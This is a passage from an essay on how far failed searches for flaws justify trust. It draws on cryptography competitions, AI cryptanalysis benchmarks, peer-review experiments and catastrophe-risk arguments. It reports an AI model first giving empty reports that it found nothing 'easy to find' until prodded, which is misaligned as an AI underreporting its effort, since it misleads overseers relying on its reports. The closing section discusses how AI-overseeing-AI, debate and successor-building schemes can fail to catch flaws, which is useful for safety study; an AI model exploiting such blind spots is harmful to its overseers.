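The one-in-100 figure also assumes that schemes fail independently. Four of NIST's ten failures (LAKE, LOCKER, Ouroboros-R and RQC) belong to the same family and were broken in the same paper, and two more (LEDAkem and LEDApkc) were broken together in another. The ten failures therefore came from six separate discoveries, which are much weaker evidence that NIST's judgement was worse than chance.

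Bernstein was not a neutral observer. He belonged to the teams behind several of the 69 submissions, including Classic McEliece, NTRU Prime and SPHINCS+, all of which his table lists as unbroken, and he helped break four others. He is also a persistent critic of NIST, and has gone to court to obtain its documents about the competition. None of this makes the tallies wrong, since each break rests on a published attack that other cryptographers can check, and his rule for doubtful cases favours the schemes. But he had to choose how to count seven of the selected submissions, which NIST merged into three. If each merger counts once, 7 of NIST's 24 choices failed (29%), and so did 9 of the 44 survivors (20%). That raises the ceiling on d to 70%, and the maximum factor by which survival could have multiplied the odds to 3.3. A critic could reasonably prefer these figures, but even with them, surviving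 a year of public attack by professional cryptographers is rather weak evidence that a scheme is secure.

### A lemma in KINDI

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., July 2026) added to the tallies by having five AI models attack 191 cryptographic schemes, most of them entrants in NIST's competitions. Each model could read a scheme's source code and had to write a program that broke it without human help. Another program then checked the attack by running it against fresh secret keys.

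One of the schemes was KINDI, which survived the first round of the post-quantum competition but was not selected by NIST. In many encryption schemes of this type, the recipient guards against attacks by encrypting each decrypted message again and rejecting it unless the result matches the encrypted message received. KINDI's designers left this step out to save time. They justified this with a lemma, a small theorem in the security proof, that only one encrypted message could produce any given key. The lemma is false, because someone can alter an encrypted message slightly and the recipient may still arrive at the same key. Claude Mythos 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, used this flaw to learn the secret key by sending altered messages and seeing which ones still worked.

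As far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had published the error before. KINDI omitted a standard check, and the mistake was in the proof that the check was unnecessary. A reviewer who noticed the omission would have found that proof and may have stopped worrying, so the document meant to reassure reviewers may have made the flaw harder to see.

The benchmark also found a gap in LIMA, another scheme that NIST had dropped. Its specification doesn't require programmers to reject messages encoded in a non-standard way, so someone could follow it and still build an insecure system. This may not count as a break by Bernstein's rules, because he excludes faults that come only from software. The table shows his tallies and how they would change if both schemes counted as broken.

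| Group of submissions | Number | Broken by November 2023 | With KINDI and LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 (48%) | 35 (51%) |
| Unbroken after round one | 48 | 12 (25%) | 14 (29%) |
| Selected by NIST | 28 | 10 (36%) | 10 (36%) |
| Unbroken but not selected | 20 | 2 (10%) | 4 (20%) |

If we count both, the first round caught at most 60% of the flawed schemes, and surviving it multiplied the odds that a scheme was sound by at most 2.5. NIST had rejected both added schemes, as one would expect if Bernstein's more innocent explanation is right and those schemes looked safe because they had received little attention.

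### HAWK

NIST later opened a separate competition for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. One entrant was a lattice scheme called HAWK. According to its specification, the designers' proofs gave them confidence in the design, and their own attempts to attack it gave them confidence in the key sizes. NIST's *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2* encouraged outsiders to attack the candidates too and to look for errors in their specifications and proofs. HAWK advanced to the third round on 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026).

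Cryptographers already knew roughly where HAWK might be vulnerable. In 2024, one group discovered that a symmetry in the lattice undermined an assumption behind the scheme, and the HAWK team amended the assumption. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) then proved that anyone who knew another, less trivial symmetry could recover a secret key with far less computation, which would halve the scheme's security in bits. They didn't know of such a symmetry and regarded their work as support for the amended assumption.

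Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos 5, found a weakness in HAWK. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how several copies of the model worked together, reading the literature and running experiments. One copy rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before another made it work. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave project management advice.

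Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, estimate that the attack recovers a key in 2^108 operations for the smaller of HAWK's two proposed sizes, down from 2^150, and in 2^182 for the larger, down from 2^288. These reductions are somewhat smaller than Anthropic suggests when it describes the attack as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. Nobody could carry out even the smaller computation, but 2^108 is far below the 2^143 that Bernstein used as his threshold, so HAWK is broken by his definition. Straznickas and Weis also recovered a complete key, in a few hours on one server, from a miniature version that the designers had published as a target.

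Anthropic had an interest in making its model look capable, so it matters that the HAWK team, which had the most to lose, accepted the result. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the team confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published the attack. The team explained that simple repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make HAWK uncompetitive. The candidate list on NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* page confirms the withdrawal.

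In June 2026, HAWK had come through two rounds of expert review over two years with no serious attack. The flaw was there all along, and a capable reviewer found it in less than three days of intensive work. The attack built on published work, including a paper that described what to look for. A team of human specialists with $100,000 to spend might have found it too. If so, the flaw went unnoticed for two years more because specialists had little time to spare for HAWK than because it was well hidden. Either way, people had given the review more weight than it deserved, and they could not have known this from the review itself.

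### How good the new reviewers are

HAWK became famous because the search succeeded, and one success can't show how often AI reviewers miss flaws. The benchmark gives a better idea. Researchers already knew of a practical attack on 49 of its 191 schemes. Mythos 5 broke 42 of those 49 (86%), and GLM-5.2, the weakest of the five models, broke 32 (65%). These rates measure d, which has been measured for hardly any human reviewer, but they are hard to interpret. The attacks were public, so a model may have remembered some of them from its training. And about 22% of each model's successes exploited bugs in the software that came with a scheme rather than flaws in its design.

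No model broke SIKE, even though the attack on it had been public since 2022. Fluri and colleagues found that when the models failed, they had usually spotted the right weakness but run out of time to write a working program. A reviewer who only has to report a weakness doesn't need a working program, so the 86% figure may understate how often Mythos 5 would have noticed one.

Fluri and colleagues had found no published practical attack on 138 of the remaining 142 schemes. The models broke 14 of the 142 at full strength. They exploited software bugs in ten and gaps in the specification in two, including LIMA. Only KINDI and SpoC, an entrant in NIST's competition for lightweight ciphers, had a real flaw in the design. One version of SpoC skips an initial scrambling step when it encrypts an empty message with no accompanying data. An attacker who requests encryptions of one empty message and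 one short message can work backwards to the full key. Two of the models discovered this attack independently, with the same two requests. Earlier public attacks had worked only on weakened or smaller versions of SpoC.

Anyone who asked what happens when the message is empty could have found the flaw in SpoC, and programmers routinely test their code with empty inputs. Expert review evidently misses simple flaws as well as subtle ones.

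An AI reviewer can also find nothing because it hasn't really searched. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to improve the known attacks on weakened versions of AES, its first reports were empty. The model wrote that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". The researcher replied that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and so don't try. After several more such messages and about three days of work, the model found a faster attack. Anyone who had accepted the first report would have counted the model as one more expert who had looked for an attack and found none.

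### Errors planted in manuscripts

Cryptographers can count only the flaws that somebody eventually finds, but researchers who plant errors in a paper know exactly how many there are. *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (Godlee, Gale and Martyn, 1998) reports an experiment of this kind. The researchers added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had already accepted, then sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, of whom 221 returned a report. On average, a reviewer commented on two of the eight. Neither hiding the authors' names from the reviewers nor asking the reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to this number.

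Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran a larger experiment at the same journal, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* They sent 607 reviewers three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors planted in it. Some reviewers received training after the first paper, either in a workshop or from a self-study package. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training had only a small effect.

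So a referee noticed between a quarter and a third of the serious errors. If a paper either was sound or contained one such error, and a referee had a 29% chance of reporting the error, a clean report would multiply the odds that the paper was sound by about 1.4. Three referees like this would together catch about 64% of errors, the same as the ceiling for the first round of NIST's competition, but only if they worked independently and every error were equally easy to see. In the study by Schroter and colleagues, some errors were easier to see than others. Referees most often noticed biased assignment of patients to treatments, which was mentioned by more than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper. For the average to stay near 29%, most of the other errors must have been harder to spot, so extra referees would mostly find the easy ones again.

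These figures probably understate slightly how many flaws referees notice. A referee who has found two fatal problems may see no point in listing any of the other seven they noticed, because a journal needs only one good reason to reject a paper. But the reviewers who did not recommend rejection are the ones whose reports would have reassured an editor, and fewer than 40% of them mentioned the biased assignment.

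AI systems did no better in an early test on scientific papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 83 published papers containing 91 errors that had led to corrections or retractions. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched an error on the list, though some of the others may have been real mistakes that nobody had yet acknowledged. Across eight runs, the models rarely found the same errors twice. Those models are now well over a year old, and newer ones would probably do better, judging by their attacks on ciphers. A new test would still have to count false alarms, because somebody has to check every objection. The model that devised the new attack on AES took only about a week, but two researchers at Anthropic needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that the attack was correct.

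### Why AES has held

AES is the best evidence that a failed search for flaws can justify trust. NIST adopted it in 2001, it has had more scrutiny than almost any other cipher, and nobody has published a practical attack on it. The 2026 attack doesn't change this, because it works only on a version of AES-128 that scrambles its input in seven rounds instead of the full ten. It also requires the victim to encrypt about 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing under a single key, which could never happen in practice. Anthropic hasn't run the whole attack, but estimates from tests of its separate parts that it is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack of its type.

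Much of the difference between AES and HAWK is the amount of work people have put into breaking them. AES protects a large share of the world's data, so an attack would make a cryptographer famous, and its design hasn't changed in 25 years. HAWK was one candidate among many, and its designers had recently revised one of the assumptions behind it. AES also gives an attacker less to work with. A signature scheme like HAWK needs some mathematical structure that lets the owner of a key do what nobody else can, and that structure may have consequences the designers didn't intend, such as the symmetry in HAWK's lattice.

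Cryptanalysts regularly break versions of AES with fewer rounds. According to Fluri and colleagues, the best attacks take about 2^16 steps for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven. These successes show that cryptanalysts can find weaknesses in this cipher when they exist, and give a rough idea of how far the full version is from being broken. A reviewer who reports only that the full cipher seems fine provides neither kind of evidence. Still, an entirely new kind of attack need not advance one round at a time. HAWK's designers had also published a miniature version for people to attack, but it didn't help until somebody found the right idea.

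AES alone is a poor measure of how well public review works, because people cite it for having survived. It was one of 15 candidates in its competition, and Bernstein cites his earlier estimate that a cipher entered in that competition had about a one-in-three chance of being publicly broken within a year. NIST did pick AES before the 25 years of further attacks began, so those years were a fair test of its choice. But NIST also picked SIKE for the fourth round of its post-quantum competition, and SIKE was broken within weeks.

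### From ciphers to safety plans

The cryptographers who reviewed NIST's candidates had advantages that the reviewer of a safety plan usually lacks. The designers had to state exactly what an attacker must not be able to do. Anyone who suspected a flaw could often prove it by running a program, and could expect to gain a reputation from it. Hundreds of people with different skills could look at the same published documents. If a year of review under these conditions caught at most 60 to 70% of the flawed schemes, a mayor who reads a plan alone for a week should assume a considerably lower chance of catching a flaw. The mayor is closer to a journal referee, who also reads alone and usually can't rerun the experiment.

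Ciphers face a harsher test than most plans. A cipher fails if any attacker can do slightly better than its designers promised, whereas a bridge only has to withstand weather and traffic. So the high failure rate among the 69 submissions doesn't carry over to bridges. It may carry over better to plans for controlling a capable AI system, if the system might look for ways around them. But the harsher test affects only the prior probability that a design is flawed. An engineer reviewing a bridge could miss as large a share of the flaws, even if there are fewer of them.

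Both kinds of evidence also exclude flaws that nobody has yet imagined. Somebody eventually found every flaw in Bernstein's table, and the experimenters in the journal studies had thought of every error before they planted it. A reviewer's chance of catching an unimagined flaw could be far lower than any of these percentages.

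## Unknown unknowns and what they add to the risk

A plan can fail in a way nobody has imagined, and the mayor has to decide how much risk to allow for that.

A known risk is a danger that a reviewer can describe and assign a probability, such as Godzilla losing the fight. A known unknown is a question the reviewer is aware of but can't answer, such as whether a wounded Godzilla would still obey commands. The reviewer can prepare for either answer or pay someone to investigate. An unknown unknown is a failure the reviewer hasn't thought of, so the reviewer has nothing to investigate.

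On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in an experiment called Castle Bravo. The designers predicted a yield of four to eight megatons, but it was 15, and the fallout killed a fisherman on a Japanese boat. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain in *Probing the Improbable* that the designers' model had neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. The predicted range presumably allowed for the things the designers knew they were unsure of, but it couldn't allow for a reaction that wasn't in the model.

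"Unknown" here means unknown to a particular reviewer. After Babbage broke Thwaites's version of the Vigenère cipher, he knew a method of attack that was not published for another nine years, so it was an unknown unknown for the cipher's users. Reviewers have good reason to consult widely, because somebody else may have thought of a failure they missed, but consulting doesn't help with a failure that nobody has thought of.

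Vague worries are harder to classify. An engineer who objects that the two monsters "might interact in some way we don't expect" has named a topic rather than a failure. A reasonable test is whether the engineer can say what would happen if the worry were right, or what safeguard would prevent it. Researchers who worry that the monsters might join forces can look for signs of friendship between them, but a worry that the monsters might do something odd gives them nothing in particular to look for. Most real worries fall somewhere between these two. Even a very vague worry is useful if it helps researchers decide which part of the plan to examine again and how much probability to reserve for failures they haven't foreseen.

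### A hypothesis without content

A reviewer who lists every failure they can think of and assigns all the remaining probability to success assumes that the list is complete. The usual fix is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "something not on my list". *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* defines the catch-all for scientific theories as the hypothesis that all available theories are false. The paper discusses eliminative inference, in which people rule out the available theories until one remains and then infer that it is true. A reviewer who rules out one possible failure after another and concludes that the plan is safe is reasoning in the same way.

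Assigning a probability to the catch-all hypothesis is easy, but updating it on evidence is hard, because Bayes' theorem requires the probability of that evidence under each hypothesis. Suppose the mayor thinks there is a 40% chance that the plan is sound, a 30% chance that Godzilla will ignore commands, and a 30% chance that something else is wrong. The researchers then rehearse on an uninhabited island, and Godzilla obeys. This result was certain if the plan is sound, and had a 20% chance if Godzilla will ignore commands. The mayor also needs its probability if something else is wrong, which is hard to estimate without knowing what that something is.

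That depends on what the unlisted fault is. A weak radio link would probably have spoiled the rehearsal, but a tendency to panic at the sight of Mega-Godzilla would not have shown up at all. These are only illustrations, since any fault the mayor has thought of belongs on the list. The probability that the plan is sound rises to 87% if the mayor assumes that any unlisted fault would have spoiled the rehearsal, but only to 53% if the mayor assumes that none would have. The description "something not on my list" gives the mayor no reason to prefer either assumption.

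A review that finds no flaws is easier to interpret than the rehearsal. It can be evidence against the failures the reviewer can imagine, but it can't change the relative odds of a sound plan and one whose only flaw the reviewer would never think of.

The probability given to the catch-all therefore has to come from another source, such as the track record of similar plans. Of the 48 ciphers still unbroken after the first round of NIST's post-quantum competition, cryptographers later broke at least a quarter. Someone judging one of those ciphers in 2019 would have done well to assign a probability of about 25% to "an attack that nobody has published", even if they couldn't describe one.

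### Unconceived alternatives

In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that even the best scientists should expect gaps in their lists of alternatives. According to a review by Votsis, Stanford's argument is that scientists throughout history have failed to conceive of alternative theories that the available evidence supported about as well as the theories they accepted. Stanford thinks it very unlikely that today's scientists have exhausted the plausible alternatives when their predecessors could not (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023, *Conceiving the Inconceivable*).

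Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth, an example from Ord and his co-authors, illustrates this well. Kelvin calculated from the Earth's temperature and the way it conducts heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. He didn't account for the additional heat from radioactive decay, because nobody had discovered radioactivity yet. A reviewer could have checked every line of his calculation and still not have known to object to the omission.

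Dellsén (2017), in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, replies to Stanford by using probability to analyse the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". He argues that a theory's chance of having unconceived rivals depends on social and historical factors, such as how scientists organise their work and how long ago they first accepted the theory. If many people have had the motive and time to think of a rival and none has succeeded, their failure is some evidence that no good rival exists.

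This reply gives more reason to trust AES, which has withstood 25 years of attacks, than to trust the Godzilla plan, which is new and has had perhaps a dozen readers.

A plan may work even if the theory behind it is false. Ord and colleagues ask only whether a theory is adequate for its purpose. Newton's mechanics, for example, is wrong about electrons but adequate for many purposes. An unconceived alternative endangers a plan only if it makes different predictions about something the plan depends on. Engineers who build an ordinary bridge rely on physics that other engineers have tested under nearly the same conditions. Researchers who want to control a new kind of monster have no such tests to rely on, so Stanford's argument about unconceived alternatives should worry them much more.

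### Revising beliefs when a new possibility turns up

Economists and philosophers call it "growing awareness" when someone comes to consider a possibility that had never occurred to them. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't cover this case, because it only redistributes probability among hypotheses a person already has. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that adding a new possibility should leave the relative probabilities of the old ones unchanged.

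Suppose a reviewer assigns a 60% probability to the plan being sound, 30% to Godzilla losing and 10% to Godzilla ignoring commands. Somebody then points out that the monsters might join forces, and the reviewer gives this 20%. Under the proposed rule, the other possibilities share the remaining 80% in the old ratio of 6 to 3 to 1, so they drop to 48%, 24% and 8%. The rule determines these ratios, but the reviewer has to choose the 20%.

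In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson deny that rationality always requires this. An accident at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama shows how the rule can go wrong. The cables controlling the plant's safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) includes the accident in a list of things that experts overlook. Someone who had never considered such a fire would have thought losing all five systems far less likely than losing one. Thinking of the fire should raise the probability of losing all five relative to the probability of losing one, even though the person was aware of both possibilities from the start.

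In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends the catch-all and the orthodox Bayesian approach. On her account, people whose awareness grows can distinguish possibilities they had previously lumped together. The possibility that the monsters join forces was therefore always part of "something not on my list". If the mayor had set aside 20% for that hypothesis, the probability of the new possibility can come out of that 20%, and the mayor's confidence that the plan is sound need not change. A mayor with no catch-all has to become less confident every time somebody raises a new problem.

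So a reviewer who expects to hear of new problems should be less confident now, before hearing them. That expectation can be reasonable. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, start from the puzzle that growing awareness always surprises people, yet they learn to recognise when it is likely. If the mayor has heard of a new way for the plan to fail in each of the last three weeks, the mayor can't say what next week's will be but would be foolish to expect none. Three surprises in a row may even be a reason to enlarge the catch-all, because they suggest it was too small.

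### The car that won't start

Most people underestimate how much a list leaves out. The standard evidence is an experiment in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978). A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something could go wrong into branches, and the one in this experiment showed why a car might fail to start. The full version had six branches of specific causes and a seventh called "All Other Problems". The researchers asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed at least a minute by a starting failure, and to estimate how many of the delays each branch would account for.

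One group of students saw the full tree. Two other groups saw trees missing three of the six branches. Their instructions said that the remaining categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", so the tree included a branch for other problems. The table gives the average answers that Slovic and his co-authors reported in 1980. The last row shows what the groups with shortened trees would have assigned to "all other problems" if they had fully allowed for the missing branches, judging by the first group's answers.

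| Cause of the failure | Full tree (93 students) | Starting, ignition and mischief removed (29) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
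| "All other problems" with full allowance | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

Removing the starting system, the ignition and mischief from the tree took out causes worth 39 percentage points. "All other problems" rose by only about six points, and the rest of the missing probability went to the battery, the fuel system and the engine. A follow-up study found the same pattern, and also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start at all. If this carries over to safety plans, a plan that leaves out a kind of failure will look safer overall, even to readers warned that its list is incomplete.

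The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. Mechanics who saw the full tree gave 6% to other problems. Those who saw the tree without starting, ignition and mischief gave 21.5%, when they should have given 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems slightly harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing probability to other problems, while students who saw the same shortened tree moved about 16%. But only 16 mechanics saw that tree, and they still failed to account for more than half of the missing probability, even though the diagram was about their own trade.

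The experiment shows that the groups gave inconsistent answers, but not which group was closest to the truth about cars. People might also have a good reason to neglect the last branch. If someone hands you a diagram of a problem's causes, it is natural to assume that it includes the main ones. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation, which they call credibility, against two others. The other two were that people can't easily think of the missing causes and that the categories are ambiguous. Even if the students' assumption was reasonable, the mayor should be wary of making it, because the people who listed the monster problems are the ones asking for permission.

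*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) again found that people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors but still didn't allow fully for the missing branches. It also found that people who had to come up with many reasons for a failure gave less probability to "all other problems" than people who had to come up with only a few. Thinking of many reasons felt difficult, and they apparently took the difficulty as a sign that few problems remained. Further experiments suggested that people who know little about the subject go by how hard it feels to think of causes, while those who know more go by the causes they think of.

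A reviewer without much expertise could work hard for a week, struggle to think of a twentieth way for the plan to fail, and end up more reassured than someone who stopped after five. The struggle may only reflect how little the reviewer knows about what could go wrong.

### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues offer a way to put a number on unforeseen failures without describing them. Suppose experts publish a report arguing that an activity has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument is sound. The experts have estimated P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if their argument is sound. The chance that people care about is

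P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose that one in a thousand arguments of this quality is faulty, and that the chance of catastrophe is 1% if this argument is faulty. The possibility that the argument is sound then contributes almost exactly one in a million to the risk. The possibility that it is faulty contributes 1/1,000 × 1/100, or ten in a million. The total risk is about 11 in a million, and roughly ten elevenths of it comes from the possibility that the experts have made a mistake.

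If the experts add more safeguards and reduce their own figure to one in a billion, the total falls only from 11 in a million to 10 in a million. Reducing it much further requires making the argument less likely to be faulty, or making a catastrophe less likely if the argument is faulty. Choosing pessimistic values for the quantities in the model doesn't solve the problem either, because the model itself may be wrong.

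The other three numbers in the formula are harder to get than the experts' estimate. To estimate how often arguments are faulty, Ord and colleagues look first at retractions. One analysis of a large biomedical database found that journals had retracted about six papers in 100,000. It estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Even that is a lower bound on serious errors, since a journal retracts a paper only after somebody notices what is wrong with it. Calculation errors are also common. Hospital staff get roughly 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, and about 11% of the statistical results in a random sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained mistakes.

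Most of those statistical mistakes were slips in rounding or copying, and few would have reversed a paper's conclusion. People who assess rare catastrophes also have more time to check their calculations than a nurse on a busy ward. Allowing for this, Ord and colleagues suggest one mistake per thousand simple calculations as a reasonable guess. A long argument contains many calculations, and it also depends on a theory and a model. Kelvin relied on a flawed theory, the Castle Bravo designers had an inadequate model, and NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another treated them as metric. If an argument's theory, model and calculations each have an independent 99% chance of being right, there is a 97% chance that all three are right. That may be too high for an elaborate new design, since about half of the ciphers that professional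 teams submitted to NIST's post-quantum competition were less secure than their designers had argued.

### Colliders

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, some people worried it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars we can see. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation.

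That analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being faulty, which is more than a million times the risk it was meant to establish.

The cosmic-ray argument turned out to have a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that even if such collisions usually destroyed planets, everyone alive to consider the question would be on a planet that had survived. The Earth's survival is therefore not sufficient evidence that the collisions are safe. They corrected for this and found a risk below one in a trillion per year.

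The experts had missed a real flaw, but the conclusion still held once the flaw was corrected. Ord and colleagues emphasise that the collider had been operating on the basis of a faulty safety report. The case also shows that a faulty argument can have a true conclusion, and how often that happens determines P(X | not A).

The concern about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was that it might create black holes. The main safety analysis, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, had three layers. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would vanish almost at once. If those theories are wrong, the black holes would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger from charged black holes. If that is wrong too, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.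 Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each layer matters only if the one before it fails.

They still didn't think the analysis should settle the question. Suppose society would accept an expected loss of no more than 1,000 lives. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being faulty, which they considered generous, the chance of disaster given a faulty argument would have to be below 0.15%. They had seen no case for a figure that low, though they admitted that nobody has much idea what the right figure is. The catch-all presents the same difficulty, because "the argument is faulty" doesn't describe what happens next.

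At an Oxford conference, Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Such a number can describe the risk if a set of physical assumptions is correct, but it can't be a reasonable estimate of the total risk from the collider, because the chance that a physicist has made a mistake is far larger. The collider has since run for years without destroying anything, but this doesn't settle how large the risk was, because a one-in-a-million risk would almost certainly have produced the same result.

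Some people have complained that this reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of any way dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so and the two risks cancel out. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion and their method raises this to one in a million. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong should still estimate the risk at about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

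They say that the correction matters mainly for very small risks, since an extra one in a million makes no practical difference to a risk of 10%. That is true if faulty arguments are rare and usually harmless. But the physicists were arguing for the safety of something that was probably safe anyway, whereas the mayor's advisers are arguing that their safeguards will make something extremely dangerous safe. If the advisers are wrong, the danger is still there.

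Suppose the advisers claim that Tokyo has only a one-in-1,000 chance of destruction. The mayor thinks there is a 20% chance that their argument is faulty, and a 90% chance that Tokyo will be destroyed if it is. The total risk is then about 18%. If a review that had a 50% chance of exposing a faulty argument finds nothing, the 20% falls to 11% and the total risk to about 10%, which is still about a hundred times what the advisers claim. The 90% could be lower if the plan can survive surprises.

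### Whether unseen flaws can be counted

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and later catching some more. If 40% of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 40% of the fish in the lake. This method is called capture-recapture, and software engineers also use it to estimate how many bugs remain in a program.

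Suppose Ana finds 12 flaws in a plan, Ben finds ten, and four of the flaws are on both lists. Ana has found four of the ten flaws that Ben found, or 40%. If she is equally good at finding the flaws that Ben missed, the 12 she found are 40% of the total, so the plan has 12 / 0.4 = 30 flaws. Together, Ana and Ben have found 18, which leaves 12 that neither has seen.

We can learn a lot this way about flaws that nobody can describe, but a small change in the overlap changes the estimate considerably. With three flaws in common instead of four, it would be 40 instead of 30, and with five it would be 24. The estimate also assumes that Ana's chance of finding a flaw doesn't depend on whether Ben has found it. In practice, both reviewers tend to find the easy flaws, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too low. If the plan had another 30 flaws that neither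 reviewer had the training to notice, their lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 30, although the true total would be 60.

The estimate can also be too high. If Ana concentrates on the monsters' behaviour while Ben checks the electronics, they will find few of the same flaws, however thorough they are. Someone who didn't know they had divided the work would conclude that hundreds of flaws remained.

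When both reviewers find nothing, the method has no data. The estimate is the product of the two reviewers' counts divided by the number of flaws they both found, which here is zero divided by zero and therefore undefined. The plan might have no flaws, or it might have 30 that both reviewers are bad at finding. A common correction for small samples adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which gives an estimate of zero flaws. But it gives that estimate whenever both reviewers find nothing, however little of the plan they read.

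The mayor may still learn something from an earlier draft. Suppose Ana and Ben found their 18 flaws in the first version, the designers repaired all of them, and the same two people find nothing in the second. If the 12 remaining flaws were as easy to find as the first 18, the chance that both reviewers would miss every one would be about one in 60,000. So either the estimate of 12 was too high or the remaining flaws are harder for Ana and Ben to see, and the mayor can't tell which from their second review.

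## Brittle plans, which one unforeseen fault can ruin

In *Godzilla Strategies*, Wentworth argues that if the mayor's advisers are wrong, nobody will be able to notice the mistake and fix it in time to save Tokyo. His first premise is that something unforeseen will go wrong, because nothing ever goes exactly according to plan, especially a fight between two giant monsters. His second is that the plan is brittle, so whatever goes wrong will be disastrous and impossible to put right. If both premises are true, the plan will fail, and the mayor can know this without knowing how it will fail. Designers who reply that they have dealt with problems X, Y and Z haven't challenged either premise.

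Wentworth applies the argument to three arrangements of AI systems. In each, the part that might fail is also the part people rely on to notice failure. People use one AI to oversee another because they can't spot the relevant problems without help, so they won't spot the ones the overseer misses. When two AIs debate in front of a human judge, the judge depends on them to expose each other's errors and has no other way to learn of an error that neither mentions. When one AI helps to build its successor, people have to trust the parent's work, because if they had a better way to detect bad aims in the successor, they would already have used it on the parent.

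One commenter under the essay objected that "something goes wrong" can mean very different things. Nobody can recover if an AI kills everyone, but if an AI starts to behave dangerously and somebody shuts it off, people can find out what happened and try again. The commenter also doubted the reasoning about successors. A parent might have good aims but little ability, while its successor is more capable and has bad aims, so a check that the parent passed could still catch the successor.

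Safety engineers distinguish hazardous states from accidents. *Hazardous States and Accidents* explains that an accident requires both a system in a hazardous state and unfavourable conditions around it. A lorry with worn brakes is in a hazardous state, but it crashes only when it has to stop suddenly. Until then, a mechanic can find the worn brakes and replace them. A fault is recoverable if it leaves enough time for somebody to notice it and act. Wentworth worries that, with AI overseers, the hazardous state could last for months with nobody able to see it.

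### Measuring brittleness

Wentworth writes as though any error would ruin a Godzilla plan, but brittleness comes in degrees. Let m be the average number of faults that will turn up in use and that the designers didn't foresee. Let c be the chance that any one of them is fatal, meaning that it causes total and irrecoverable failure. The plan then meets mc fatal faults on average. If there are n independent occasions when a fatal fault could arise, each with probability mc/n, the chance that none does is (1 − mc/n)ⁿ. For large n this is very close to e^(−mc), so

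chance of failure = 1 − e^(−mc)

The table shows the chance that a plan fails, for different values of m and c.

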